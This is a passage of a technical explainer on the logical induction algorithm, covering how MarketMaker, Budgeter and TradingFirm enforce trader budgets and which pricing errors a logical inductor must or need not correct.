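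*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that polynomial time is a convenient choice but not an essential one. The blog post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows how to get a stronger reasoner from an ordinary logical inductor by using only its prices from days 2^(2^n), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. These prices, together with the theorems announced by those days, form a logical inductor that cannot be exploited by traders who run in exponential time. This works because, by the nth of those days, the original reasoner has had to withstand traders whose running time is polynomial in 2^(2^n), which eventually exceeds any exponential function of n.

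## How the logical induction algorithm enforces budgets

Garrabrant and colleagues' program for computing a logical inductor has three parts. MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that one trader gains almost nothing. Budgeter scales down or stops the trades of any trader that is about to lose more than a set amount. TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders, each with a budget, into the single trader whose gains MarketMaker limits.

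### MarketMaker

MarketMaker receives a trader's daily order as a formula that gives the number of shares the trader would buy or sell at every possible list of prices. MarketMaker can therefore calculate how the trader would respond to a list of prices before setting them.

Suppose a trader deals in only one sentence and orders 3 − 5p shares when the price is p dollars. It buys at low prices, sells at high prices and does nothing at 60 cents, so MarketMaker can set the price at 60 cents. If a trader buys at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, where a buyer can't profit because no share is worth more than that. If a trader sells at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at zero, where a seller can't profit.

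With several sentences, the trader's order for one can depend on the price of another, so MarketMaker can't choose the prices one at a time. To show that suitable prices still exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting each price:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered.

The rule lowers any result above $1 to $1 and raises any result below zero to zero. A fixed point is a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at zero, so it can't gain in any world.

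Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. Under the theorem, any continuous rule that moves each point of a cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it is. Two prices between $0 and $1 are a point in a square, three are a point in a cube, and longer lists are points in higher-dimensional cubes. The adjustment rule is continuous because a small change in prices changes a trader's order only slightly.

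The rule can add a number of shares to a price because it only has to raise the price when the trader buys and lower it when the trader sells. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of notes on the proof, IssaRice first considers moving the price by a small fixed step. The rule would then jump wherever the trader switched from buying to selling, and the price could go up and down forever. Making the step smaller for smaller orders removes the jump.

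Repeating the rule may not lead to the fixed point. At a price of zero, the trader who orders 3 − 5p shares buys three, so the rule moves the price to $1. At $1, the trader sells two, so the rule moves the price back to zero. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, in this case 60 cents, but doesn't show how to find it.

MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one list of rational numbers after another. The fixed point may be irrational. For example, a trader who orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops trading when p is 1/√2 dollars, about 70.7 cents. MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. It can check this because an order involves finitely many sentences, so there are finitely many combinations of true and false to check. The search always ends because any prices close enough to the fixed point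 pass.

The trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on, so its total gain never reaches $1. It therefore can't exploit the market, even if it is willing to lose an unlimited amount. If there were only one trader, the algorithm would not need budgets.

### Two traders whose orders cancel

The algorithm multiplies each trader's orders by a weight, adds up the results and gives the sum to MarketMaker. MarketMaker limits only the traders' combined gains, so one trader can gain without limit if another loses just as fast.

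Suppose the deductive process announced a sentence on day 1, so each share in it is certainly worth $1. Trader A has a weight of 1/2 and buys one share every day. Trader B has a weight of 1/4 and sells two shares every day. The sum of their orders is

1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0.

The weighted trades of A and B always cancel, so their sum gains nothing at any price, and every price meets MarketMaker's requirement. The price could therefore stay at 50 cents forever. Trader A would then gain 50 cents a day without ever being at risk, so it would exploit the market. Trader B would lose $1 a day, which offsets A's gains once the weights are included.

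Now suppose B has a budget of $5. It loses $1 a day for five days and then stops. From day 6, the sum is an order to buy half a share. MarketMaker sets prices so that this order can gain at most 1/64 of a dollar on day 6, so the price must be at least 1 − 2/64 dollars, or about 96.9 cents. By day 10 it must be at least 99.8 cents.

| Through day | A's gain if B has no budget | B's loss if B has no budget | A's largest possible gain if B has $5 | B's loss if B has $5 |
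|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.50 | $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 6 | $3.00 | $6 | $2.53 | $5 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $10 | $2.56 | $5 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | $1,000 | $2.56 | $5 |

*The table assumes a price of 50 cents for the first five days, and forever if B has no budget.*

Giving B a smaller weight would not solve the problem. With a weight of 1/1,000, B could still cancel A's order by selling 500 shares a day. The list of efficient traders includes every fast program that loses money, including those that follow suicide strategies, so some will take the losing side of almost any good trade.

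### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and produces a version of the trader that never loses more than b. Let T_n be the original trader's order on day n, and let H be the sum of its orders on all earlier days. In a world W, the trader has b + W(H) dollars left, and today's order would lose −W(T_n) dollars. As long as the original trader has never been b dollars or more behind in any world that was plausible at the time, the budgeted order is

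B_n = T_n × min over W of 1 / max(1, −W(T_n)/(b + W(H))),

where the minimum covers all worlds that are plausible on day n. If the original trader has ever been b dollars or more behind, B_n is zero.

The fraction inside the formula is today's loss in the world W divided by the money the trader has left in W. If the order would make a profit in W, or lose no more than the trader has left, the maximum is 1 and the formula doesn't shrink the order for that world. Otherwise, it shrinks the order until the trader can afford the loss.

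In an example from IssaRice, someone has $10 and wants to make a trade that would lose either $30 or $50. They must scale the trade by 10/50, which limits the loss to $10 in the worse case and $6 in the other. The amount left can differ between worlds, so the largest loss doesn't always determine the scaling factor. If the trader had $10 left in the world where the trade loses $30 and $40 left in the world where it loses $50, Budgeter would scale the order by 10/30.

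Budgeter values a trader's bets together in each plausible world, so gains on one bet can offset losses on another. *Market Logic I* gives an example where a share in S costs 50 cents and a share in not-S costs 45 cents. A trader who buys a fifth of a share in each spends 19 cents and is certain to get back 20 cents. An earlier draft of the theory had a special rule that let traders exchange such a pair for cash. Budgeter doesn't need the rule, because the pair is worth 20 cents in every plausible world. If Budgeter counted the possible loss on each share separately, a trader with $5 could buy only five full pairs, even though none of them could lose money.

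Garrabrant and colleagues prove three properties of Budgeter:

1. If a trader has always been less than b dollars behind in every plausible world, up to and including today, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.
2. The budgeted trader's net worth is never below −b in any plausible world.
3. If a trader exploits the market, its budgeted version also exploits the market for some whole number b.

The first property follows from the formula, because a trader who stays less than b dollars behind can always afford its next loss.

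The second property follows from how Budgeter handles the first order it has to scale down. Until then, the budgeted trader has made the same trades as the original, so b + W(H) is the money it has left. The scaled order can lose all of this money but no more. The full order would have put the original trader more than b dollars behind, so the budgeted trader places no orders from the next day on. It keeps its shares, but its worst possible net worth can't fall further because the deductive process can only rule worlds out.

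The third property depends on the loss limit in the definition of exploitation. A trader that exploits the market has some largest possible loss, so Budgeter never interferes with it if the budget is a whole number b above that loss. A trader whose possible losses have no limit will run out of money at every budget, so the algorithm offers no protection against it.

Budgeter reduces an order gradually because MarketMaker can handle only orders that change continuously with the price. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) summarizes the algorithm with a simpler rule, which cancels an order completely if the trader can't afford it in some plausible world. But if whether the trader can afford the order depends on the day's price, a tiny change in that price can cancel the whole order.

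Suppose a trader with $5 left orders ten shares at every price, and another trader with the same weight sells five shares at every price. If the rule cancels the purchase above 50 cents, the combined order buys five shares at prices up to 50 cents and sells five above that. Before the weights are applied, this order gains at least $2.50 in some world at every price, so MarketMaker can't find a suitable price once its tolerance is small enough. Budgeter avoids the jump at 50 cents by shrinking the buyer's order gradually, from ten shares at that price to five shares at $1, where the two orders cancel. The market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh design for a different kind of bet also avoids such jumps, by requiring that a trader be able to afford its purchases at every possible price.

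### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the trader does nothing that day. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once, since some polynomial gives its program enough time.

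Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. TradingFirm runs each of them with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, all at the same time. If B_n(k, b) is trader k's order on day n with a budget of b dollars, TradingFirm's order is

F_n = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × B_n(k, b).

For example, trader 1 with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/4, and trader 2 with a budget of $3 has a weight of 1/32.

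The sum includes infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm can still calculate it. Suppose trader 3's orders so far can't have lost more than $20 at any prices. Budgets of $21 or more have no effect, so the copies of trader 3 with those budgets all place the same order. Their weights add up to 2^−23, and TradingFirm can treat them as a single copy.

The weights also limit what all the copies can lose together. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, which counts as at most b × 2^(−k−b) in the sum. Adding over all budgets gives

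1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2,

so trader k's copies lose at most 2 × 2^−k dollars. Adding over all traders gives 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = $2. TradingFirm can therefore never lose more than $2 in any plausible world, even though it contains infinitely many traders and some of them have very large budgets.

In the earlier example, suppose A and B are the first two traders on the list and all the others do nothing. Before any budget runs out, A's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and B's have a total weight of 1/4, so their orders cancel once B joins on day 2. If the price is 50 cents, B's $1 copy uses up its budget that day and its $2 copy uses up its budget on day 3. On day 4, B's copies with larger budgets still have money, but their weights are so small that they sell only an eighth of a share in total, while A's copies still buy half a share. The orders no longer cancel, and the price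 must be at least 83 cents.

### How much one trader can gain

Each day, TradingFirm works out its order as a formula in the day's prices, and MarketMaker uses that formula to set the prices. The following argument limits what trader k can gain with a budget of b dollars:

1. MarketMaker ensures that TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total, in every world.
2. All the other copies together lose at most $2 in any plausible world.
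3. The copy in question therefore adds less than $3 to TradingFirm's total, because a larger amount would leave TradingFirm with at least $1 even after the greatest possible losses.
4. Its weight is 2^(−k−b), so its own gain is less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The tenth trader, with a budget of $5, has a weight of 1/32,768 and can therefore gain less than $98,304.

| Trader's place on the list | Budget | Weight | Limit on its gain |
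|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1/4 | $12 |
| 10 | $5 | 1/32,768 | $98,304 |
| 20 | $5 | About 1 in 34 million | About $101 million |
| 10 | $20 | About 1 in 1.1 billion | About $3.2 billion |

The limit doubles with each extra dollar of budget and with each step down the list. It is finite for every trader and budget, so no budgeted trader exploits the market. By Budgeter's third property, no efficient trader exploits it either, which proves that the algorithm produces a logical inductor.

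The limit on a trader's gains could be tighter. If the tenth trader is always less than $5 behind after it joins, its copies with budgets of $6, $7 and more make the same trades as the $5 copy. Together with the $5 copy, they have twice its weight, so the trader can gain less than $49,152, which is half of what the table allows. Halving the limit makes little practical difference, since a useful trader could be millions of places down the list. The limit also covers only gains from the day a trader joins, but its earlier trades, had they been allowed, would have added at most a finite amount.

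### Why traders need more than one budget

TradingFirm uses every budget because there is no general way to tell how much a trader needs. Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence each day at 50 cents, and the deductive process announces that sentence on day 20. With a budget of $5, the trader has nothing left after ten days, and Budgeter stops it permanently. Its ten shares turn out to be worth $10, but it can't use that money to buy more. With a budget of $10, it has spent $9.50 by the end of day 19, so it can keep buying after the announcement for as long as the price is too low.

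Giving every trader the same large budget would not be enough. If that budget were $1,000, the algorithm might not correct a mistake that only a trader willing to risk $1,001 could exploit. If Budgeter instead gave traders more money whenever they ran out, trader B could keep losing $1 a day, and its losses would again pay for A's gains.

Giving every trader $1 might not be enough, even with versions of the good traders that make very small trades. Smaller trades reduce the amount a trader needs, but its place on the list determines when it joins, and joining late can increase its risk. For example, the tenth trader might make $100 in its first nine days and then risk $50 of that profit. TradingFirm's version joins on day 10 without the $100, so it could lose $50 it doesn't have. A version that makes trades a hundredth of the size would need less money if it joined on the same day, but it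 has a different place on the list. If it joins later, it may miss more of the early profits and still need more than $1.

Whole-dollar budgets are enough because, as IssaRice points out, the proof only requires that budgets can be as large as necessary. For example, if a trader needs a budget of $7.30, the copy of it with an $8 budget will do.

### The cost in computing time

The algorithm takes an enormous amount of computing time. If an order involves ten sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 possible price lists. It may have to check each one against 1,024 combinations of true and false. The number of sentences grows as more traders join, and MarketMaker has to try finer fractions because the allowed gain halves every day.

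Budgeter adds computation by checking a trader's past and present orders in every plausible world. Each check produces a formula in the day's prices, which becomes part of the order that MarketMaker evaluates for every price list it tries.

The number of budgets can grow quickly. An efficient trader can order 2^n shares on day n, because it can write that number with about n binary digits. By day 30, this trader could have lost more than $1 billion, so TradingFirm's formula includes more than a billion budgets for it. A faster program could skip copies of the trader that have already stopped trading and combine copies that place the same orders, but Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm for a clear proof rather than speed. They don't give an exact running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

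Much of this computing time goes to calculating prices for all the traders at once. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) instead describes a learner that holds an auction among its hypotheses, limits each hypothesis's bid to its wealth, and needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

Even with a faster algorithm, no program can predict how long a logical inductor for arithmetic will take to recognize each theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by supposing that a program could name a day after which the price of any given theorem would stay within a chosen distance of $1. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking its price after the predicted days for smaller and smaller distances. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1 and eventually fails one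 of these checks. The test would therefore determine whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do.

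## Errors that a trader with limited losses can correct

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the guarantees of logical induction by contradiction. They suppose that a logical inductor's prices have a flaw that recurs forever, then design an efficient trader that makes unlimited money from it with limited losses. No such trader can exist, so the prices can't have the flaw. It is usually easy to see how to profit from a flaw. Most of the effort in these proofs goes into limiting the trader's losses, which takes different methods for different flaws.

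### Capped holdings

Suppose the price of a sentence moves back and forth between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader can buy shares at 40 cents and sell them at 60. It ends each cycle with no shares, so its profit doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

As an earlier example showed, a trader that does this with larger and larger batches doesn't exploit the market, because each batch puts more money at risk than the last. The batches can grow even if the trader's rule never changes. For example, if it buys one share on each day when the price is low, it buys a larger batch whenever the low prices last longer than before.

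Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by capping the trader's holdings at one share. If the trader already owns a fraction H of a share, it can buy at most 1 − H and sell at most H. Its orders must also change gradually with the price. It starts buying below 45 cents and buys the full 1 − H at 40 cents or less. For example, a trader that owns nothing buys half a share at 42.5 cents. It starts selling above 55 cents and sells everything it owns at 60 cents or more.

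If the price jumps between 40 and 60 cents, the trader gains 20 cents a cycle. If the price moves more slowly, the trader may pay up to 45 cents and receive as little as 55 cents, so it gains at least 10 cents. Each share it buys costs at least 5 cents less than 50 cents, and each share it sells brings in at least 5 cents more. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, its cash in dollars is therefore at least

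0.05 × V − 0.50 × H.

H is never more than 1, and the shares the trader holds can't be worth less than zero, so the trader's net worth never falls below −50 cents in any world. V increases by two every full cycle, which makes the trader's net worth grow without limit.

The same argument works for any two prices, however close together. A price that never settled would cross some gap infinitely often, and a trader designed for that gap would exploit the market. Even a gap of a tenth of a cent would be enough, although the trader would need about 1,000 cycles to make a dollar. Every price in a logical inductor therefore converges to a limit.

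### Waiting for a proof

Once prices converge, a trader can profit from some flaws without taking any risk. Suppose the deductive process announces a sentence, but the sentence's price settles at 90 cents. A trader waits until the sentence has been announced and its price is close to 90 cents, then buys one share every day. Each share is already worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day and never has a net loss.

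The trader doesn't have to compute when to start trading. If day 5,000,000 is late enough, some efficient trader has that number written into its program, and no efficient trader, including this one, can exploit a logical inductor.

If the process refutes a sentence but the sentence's price stays above zero, a trader can profit by selling it. A trader can also profit if two sentences A and B can't both be true and the price of "A or B" settles below the sum of the prices of A and B. The trader waits until the process has ruled out A and B both being true, then buys "A or B" and sells A and B every day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the price difference.

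The proof that a logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent uses these traders. Coherent prices form a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with the axioms. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proved that prices do this if theorems cost $1, refuted sentences cost nothing, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B whenever A and B exclude each other.

### Shrinking outlays

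Waiting for a proof doesn't help with an undecidable sentence, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. Suppose the price of such a sentence, A, falls toward zero. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, a third when it drops below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

If the price goes to zero, the number of shares the trader holds grows without limit. The deductive process never refutes A, so every day there is a plausible world in which A is true and each share is worth $1. The trader can never be more than $1 behind, but its possible gain is unlimited, so it exploits the market. The price of A must therefore settle above zero. By the same argument with sales in place of purchases, it must also settle below $1.

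The gain counts even though the process never settles A. This trader spends half as much on each new bet as on the last and still gets a full share each time, whereas a doubling trader has to spend twice as much.

The proof allows very low prices. If the price settles at a tenth of a cent, the trader buys nine shares and then stops, so it can never be more than $9 ahead. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a minimum that depends on how complicated the sentence is. If the axioms don't refute it, its limiting price is at least

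C × 2^−κ,

where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. Ten extra bits of complexity lower this minimum by a factor of about 1,000.

Traders with $1 to spend can also correct bad predictions about a series of observations. Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that don't appear in the axioms, and each stands for an observation that is either 0 or 1. The universal semimeasure is a theoretical ideal of prediction that no program can compute exactly. It bases the probability of a string of observations on the programs that could produce it, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "the observations begin with this string" is always at least some fixed fraction of the string's probability under the universal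 semimeasure.

Suppose there were no such fraction. For every whole number k, a trader could then spend up to $1 on strings whose price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of that probability. By the time it has spent 50 cents, its shares have an expected payoff of at least k + 1 dollars under the universal semimeasure. If it never spends that much, the shares are so cheap that their expected payoff still passes k + 1 dollars. Either way, the shares must pay at least k + 1 dollars in some world, so the trader is at least k dollars ahead there.

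The traders with lists of digits of π had larger and larger gains, but they didn't exploit the market because no single efficient program contained all the lists. Here, one efficient program can run the whole family of traders. It can give the trader for k = 4 a weight of 1/2, the one for k = 16 a weight of 1/4, the one for k = 64 a weight of 1/8, and so on. The combined trader can lose at most $1, but its net worth reaches at least $1 in some plausible world, $3 in another, $7 in another, and so on without limit.

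### Recycled stakes

Many guarantees concern an endless list of different sentences, where the reasoner prices the nth sentence on day n. Suppose an efficient program generates a list of theorems, and the reasoner prices infinitely many of them below 90 cents when they first appear. If a trader bought all of these, its possible losses might grow without limit while it waited for the proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues' trader never holds more than one share in open positions. When the process proves a theorem, the trader's share in it is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader can safely risk that money again. The trader makes at least 10 cents each time.

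The trader has to run in polynomial time, but checking whether the process has settled a bet can take much longer. On day n, the trader therefore spends at most n steps on each check and treats a bet as open until a check succeeds. If listing the theorems announced by day m took 2^m steps, the trader wouldn't notice a theorem from day 20 until about day 1,000,000. This delays its profits, but the trader has no deadline for earning them.

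The proofs can also take an extremely long time. Suppose the process proves the nth theorem on day 10^n. A trader that buys the first theorem on day 1 waits until day 10 for the proof. It then buys the tenth theorem and waits until day 10 billion. After that, it buys theorem number 10 billion and waits until day 10^10,000,000,000. Even so, it makes infinitely many profitable trades, so the reasoner must eventually learn to price each new theorem close to $1 on the day it appears.

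For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. They can prove it for each particular input, because a proof can go through the program's steps. A logical inductor learns to be nearly certain on day n that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

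The same trader can correct prices for sentences that look random, such as "the nth digit of π is a 7". Suppose the reasoner prices these claims below 6 cents infinitely often. The trader starts buying below 8 cents, and at 6 cents or less it buys as much as its limit of one open share allows. About 90% of its shares will turn out worthless, so it needs some assurance that its losses will not keep growing.

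A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if true sentences make up 10% of every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make using the day and the prices. The trader's purchases are one such selection, so in the long run about 10% of its shares pay $1. The trader paid at most 8 cents for each share.

After some day, the proportion that pay will always be above 9%. If the trader has bought N shares by then, its net worth in every plausible world is at least

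0.01 × N − 1 dollars,

where the $1 covers the shares that are still open. Once it has bought 1,000 shares, it is at least $9 ahead. It may do worse in the early days, when the proportion could be lower, but it makes only finitely many trades in that time. Its losses therefore have a limit, although nobody may be able to say in advance what it is.

The argument also requires the trader to buy an unlimited number of shares in total. If the total were finite, there would be some day after which the trader bought less than half a share altogether. But the process would eventually settle all the earlier bets, and the trader could then buy more than half a share. It would do so the next time the price fell below 6 cents, contradicting the half-share limit.

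A similar trader sells when the price is too high, so a logical inductor learns to price these claims at about 10 cents. In any selection from a list of theorems, 100% of the sentences are true, so the guarantee for theorems is a special case of this one.

### Stakes in proportion to wealth

A trader that buys one share on every bet can run up large losses if the reasoner's errors change direction. Suppose the reasoner prices sentences 30 cents too low on average over the first 1,000 bets, 30 cents too high on average over the first 10,000, and 30 cents too low again over the first 100,000. The trader would be $300 ahead after 1,000 bets, $3,000 behind after 10,000, and $30,000 ahead after 100,000. If the pattern continued, its losses would have no limit.

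Garrabrant and colleagues handle this case with a trader that stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth, like the earlier trader that staked a fifth of its capital on each coin toss. It starts with $1. When its wealth is w dollars, it might buy w/10 shares, hold them until it can work out the result, and then sell them at a price that should by then be accurate. A share can lose at most $1, so the trader loses at most a tenth of its wealth on each bet and never goes into debt.

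If a bet gains g dollars per share, the logarithm of the trader's wealth rises by at least 0.1 × g − 0.01. This follows from the inequality ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x², which holds when x is between −1/2 and 1/2. If the average gain over n bets is 30 cents per share, the logarithm rises by at least 0.02 × n over those bets. After the first 1,000 bets, the trader has more than $480 million.

The trader loses nearly all of its money over the next 9,000 bets, but it can't lose more than its original dollar. After 100,000 bets, it is far richer than before, because only the average gain over all its bets matters. The trader therefore exploits the market. If an efficient trader can always work out one result before the next bet, the reasoner's average error must shrink to zero.

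### Paired trades

A trader can also correct prices that should add up to $1 but don't. Suppose the reasoner is pricing shares in the output, for input n, of the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. If the three shares are priced at 30, 25 and 35 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the trader makes 10 cents without predicting the output.

In a Dutch book argument, this set of bets would be risk-free from the start. In logical induction, all three sentences are false in some plausible worlds until the deductive process rules those worlds out, so the trader could be 90 cents behind for a while. If the prices added up to $1.10, the trader would sell one share of each instead. At first, all three sentences could be true in some plausible world, where the trader would owe $3 and be $1.90 behind.

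The trader reuses its stake here too. It waits until the set of shares has the same value in every plausible world before trading another set. If the total price differed from $1 by 10 cents infinitely often, the trader would make 10 cents each time while its possible losses stayed limited. A logical inductor therefore learns to give such sentences prices that add up to about $1, even if it can't determine which one is true.

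Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to other relationships that can be written as sums. If exactly three of every seven sentences in a list are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3. If an error message from one program always implies that another program outputs 0, the price of the output is eventually at least about as high as that of the error message.

Paired trades work only if bets can offset each other. Suppose a trader sells A and B for $1.10 in total, and the axioms imply that exactly one is true but don't determine which. Once the process outputs this relationship, the trader owes exactly $1 in every plausible world and can safely sell another pair.

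*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule. In its version of the Dutch book argument, a forecasting model starts with one unit of money and must accept bets at its own prices, both before and after it updates its predictions. The model's money must cover the largest possible payment on every contract it has sold, and the contracts it holds don't reduce that requirement. If the model's earlier and later prices for a contract are inconsistent by Δ, its largest sure loss is Δ/(1 + Δ), so a 10% inconsistency can cost it about 9% of its money.

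The strict rule works well for measuring incoherence in a single set of bets. But if it applied to traders in logical induction, the trader who sold A and B would have to keep $2 in reserve for each pair forever. It would receive only $1.10 per pair, so every sale would tie up another 90 cents of its own money, and it would soon have to stop selling. The reasoner could then keep the incoherent prices.

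### The return-on-investment lemma

Many flaws give traders a guaranteed profit after a delay. A trader that takes every such opportunity can run up unlimited losses while it waits, as the earlier trader did when it bought a share in every theorem and the proofs came too slowly.

The return-on-investment lemma shows that some other trader can exploit any flaw of this kind. It concerns an endless series of traders, each of which takes one opportunity. A trader's volume, which Garrabrant and colleagues call its magnitude, is the total number of shares it ever buys or sells. A share can lose at most $1, so a trader with a volume of v cannot lose more than v dollars. The trader's return is at least ε if its net worth eventually reaches at least ε × v dollars in every world consistent with the axioms.

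The lemma requires three things:

1. A single efficient program can run all the traders, and trader k does nothing before day k.
2. Every trader has a return of at least ε, where ε is the same positive number for all of them.
3. An efficient rule can calculate each trader's lifetime volume from the prices up to the day the trader starts.

If the prices come from a logical inductor, the lemma shows that the volumes must shrink to zero, so a repeatable opportunity for guaranteed profit must disappear.

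The proof combines the traders into one that risks a pool of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues first scale down any trader with a volume above 1. When trader k starts, the combined trader multiplies all of its trades by

s_k = 1 − (sum of s_i × v_i over earlier traders that are still open),

where v_i is the volume of trader i. It thereby reserves s_k × v_k dollars for trader k. In the following example, every trader has a volume of half a share. Trader 1 finishes before trader 4 starts, and trader 2 finishes before trader 5 starts.

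| Trader starting | Earlier traders still open | Scaling factor | Money reserved for it | Total reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25¢ | 75¢ |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 12.5¢ | 87.5¢ |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 0.625 | 31.3¢ | 68.8¢ |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 0.563 | 28.1¢ | 71.9¢ |

The total reserved never exceeds $1. If each trader had a volume of 1 instead, the first would use the whole pool, and the others could do nothing until it finished.

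The combined trader has to know when it can release the money it has reserved. It does this when a trader's holdings have matured, which means that two conditions hold:

1. The trader has completed at least a fraction 1 − ε/3 of its lifetime volume.
2. Its net worth is at least (2ε/3) × v in every plausible world.

For example, suppose a trader has a volume of 1 and a return of at least 30%. Its holdings mature once it has traded at least 0.9 shares and is at least 20 cents ahead in every plausible world. After that, it can trade at most 0.1 more shares and lose at most 10 cents, so it will always be at least 10 cents ahead. The combined trader can then safely use this trader's reserve for another trader.

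Every trader's holdings eventually mature. After enough days, the trader has made nearly all of its trades, and these involve finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of true and false. Any combination in which the trader is too far behind must contradict the axioms, so the deductive process eventually rules it out. As with recycled stakes, the combined trader may take a very long time to confirm this, and it treats the holdings as open until then.

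The traders whose holdings are still open can lose at most the money reserved for them, which is never more than $1 in total. Each of the others is ahead by at least ε/3 times its reserve. The combined trader's net worth in every plausible world is therefore at least

−1 + (ε/3) × (sum of s_k × v_k over traders whose holdings have matured).

It can never fall below −1. To show that it grows without limit, suppose that infinitely many traders have a volume above some fixed number, such as 0.2, but the reserves add up to a finite amount. From some point on, all the new reserves would total less than 50 cents. Once all the earlier traders' holdings had matured, more than half of the pool would always be free. Every later trader with a volume above 0.2 would then get a reserve of more than 10 cents. There are infinitely many such traders, so the reserves can't add up to a finite amount.

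The combined trader would therefore exploit the market. This can't happen if the market is a logical inductor, so only finitely many traders can have a volume above 0.2. The same argument works for any other positive threshold, so the volumes shrink to zero.

### Using the lemma

The lemma lets Garrabrant and colleagues prove a guarantee by finding a repeatable profit, without working out a new way to limit losses. For example, suppose claims about distant digits of π always reach 10 cents at some point, but infinitely many cost only 2 cents when they first appear. Trader k watches the kth claim. If the claim costs 2 cents on day k, the trader buys one share and sells it when the price reaches 10 cents. The trader makes 8 cents on a volume of two shares, a return of 4%.

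By the lemma, the traders must eventually buy almost nothing, so new claims must stop being priced that low. In general, if every new sentence in a list will at some point reach a certain price, a logical inductor learns to give new sentences roughly that price or higher from the start. The traders close their positions by selling rather than waiting for a proof or refutation, so the guarantee also covers undecidable sentences.

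A price could also start out right and dip later. The lemma requires that a trader's volume can be calculated in advance, but a trader that watched one claim forever might buy and sell it any number of times. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by assigning a trader to each day instead of each claim. Trader k buys whatever is underpriced on day k and later sells all of it, so its volume is twice what it buys that day.

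The lemma also rules out a lasting bias. Suppose that, from some day on, the reasoner's prices since day 1 are always too low by an average of more than 20 cents. A trader that starts on day 100 has missed the first 99 days, which might have been the most profitable. To make those days matter less, it spreads its purchases over 1,000 days, buying a thousandth of a share in each new sentence until it has bought one share in total on day 1,099. The underpricing over all 1,099 days adds up to more than $219.80, and the first 99 days can account for at most $99 of this. The other 1,000 days contribute more than $120.80, and the trader makes a thousandth of that, or about 12 cents.

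Traders that start later buy smaller amounts over a longer time, but each has a volume of 1 and a return of at least 10%. Since the volumes don't shrink to zero, the lemma implies that the reasoner can't have this bias. Its average error must come arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it must converge to zero. This holds even if the results arrive very late, and it also holds for sentences selected by their price. For example, if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it must converge to about 80%.

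## Errors that can persist

A logical inductor has to correct an error only if an efficient trader could make unlimited profit from it while risking a limited amount. Errors can persist if they offer only a finite profit, take too much computing time to find, or would require a trader to risk more and more money.

### Finitely many errors of any size

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone ruined its prices on the 23rd day, for example by setting them all to zero. A trader that took a million free shares of "1 + 1 = 2" that day would make $1 million, but a trader exploits a market only if its profit is unlimited.

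The proof turns a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits another. Suppose two markets have the same prices from day 24 on, and some trader exploits the first. A new trader in the second market stores the first market's prices from before day 24 and uses them whenever its rule calls for a price from that period. From day 24 on, it places the same orders as the original trader. The two traders' net worths therefore differ only by a fixed amount, which depends on what each gained or lost in the first 23 days. Since the original trader has limited losses and unlimited gains, so does the new one.

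The definition of exploitation excludes every finite profit, so no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner is a logical inductor. For the same reason, correcting a finite number of prices can't turn a market that isn't a logical inductor into one that is. Neither result depends on the loss limit or the traders' computing time.

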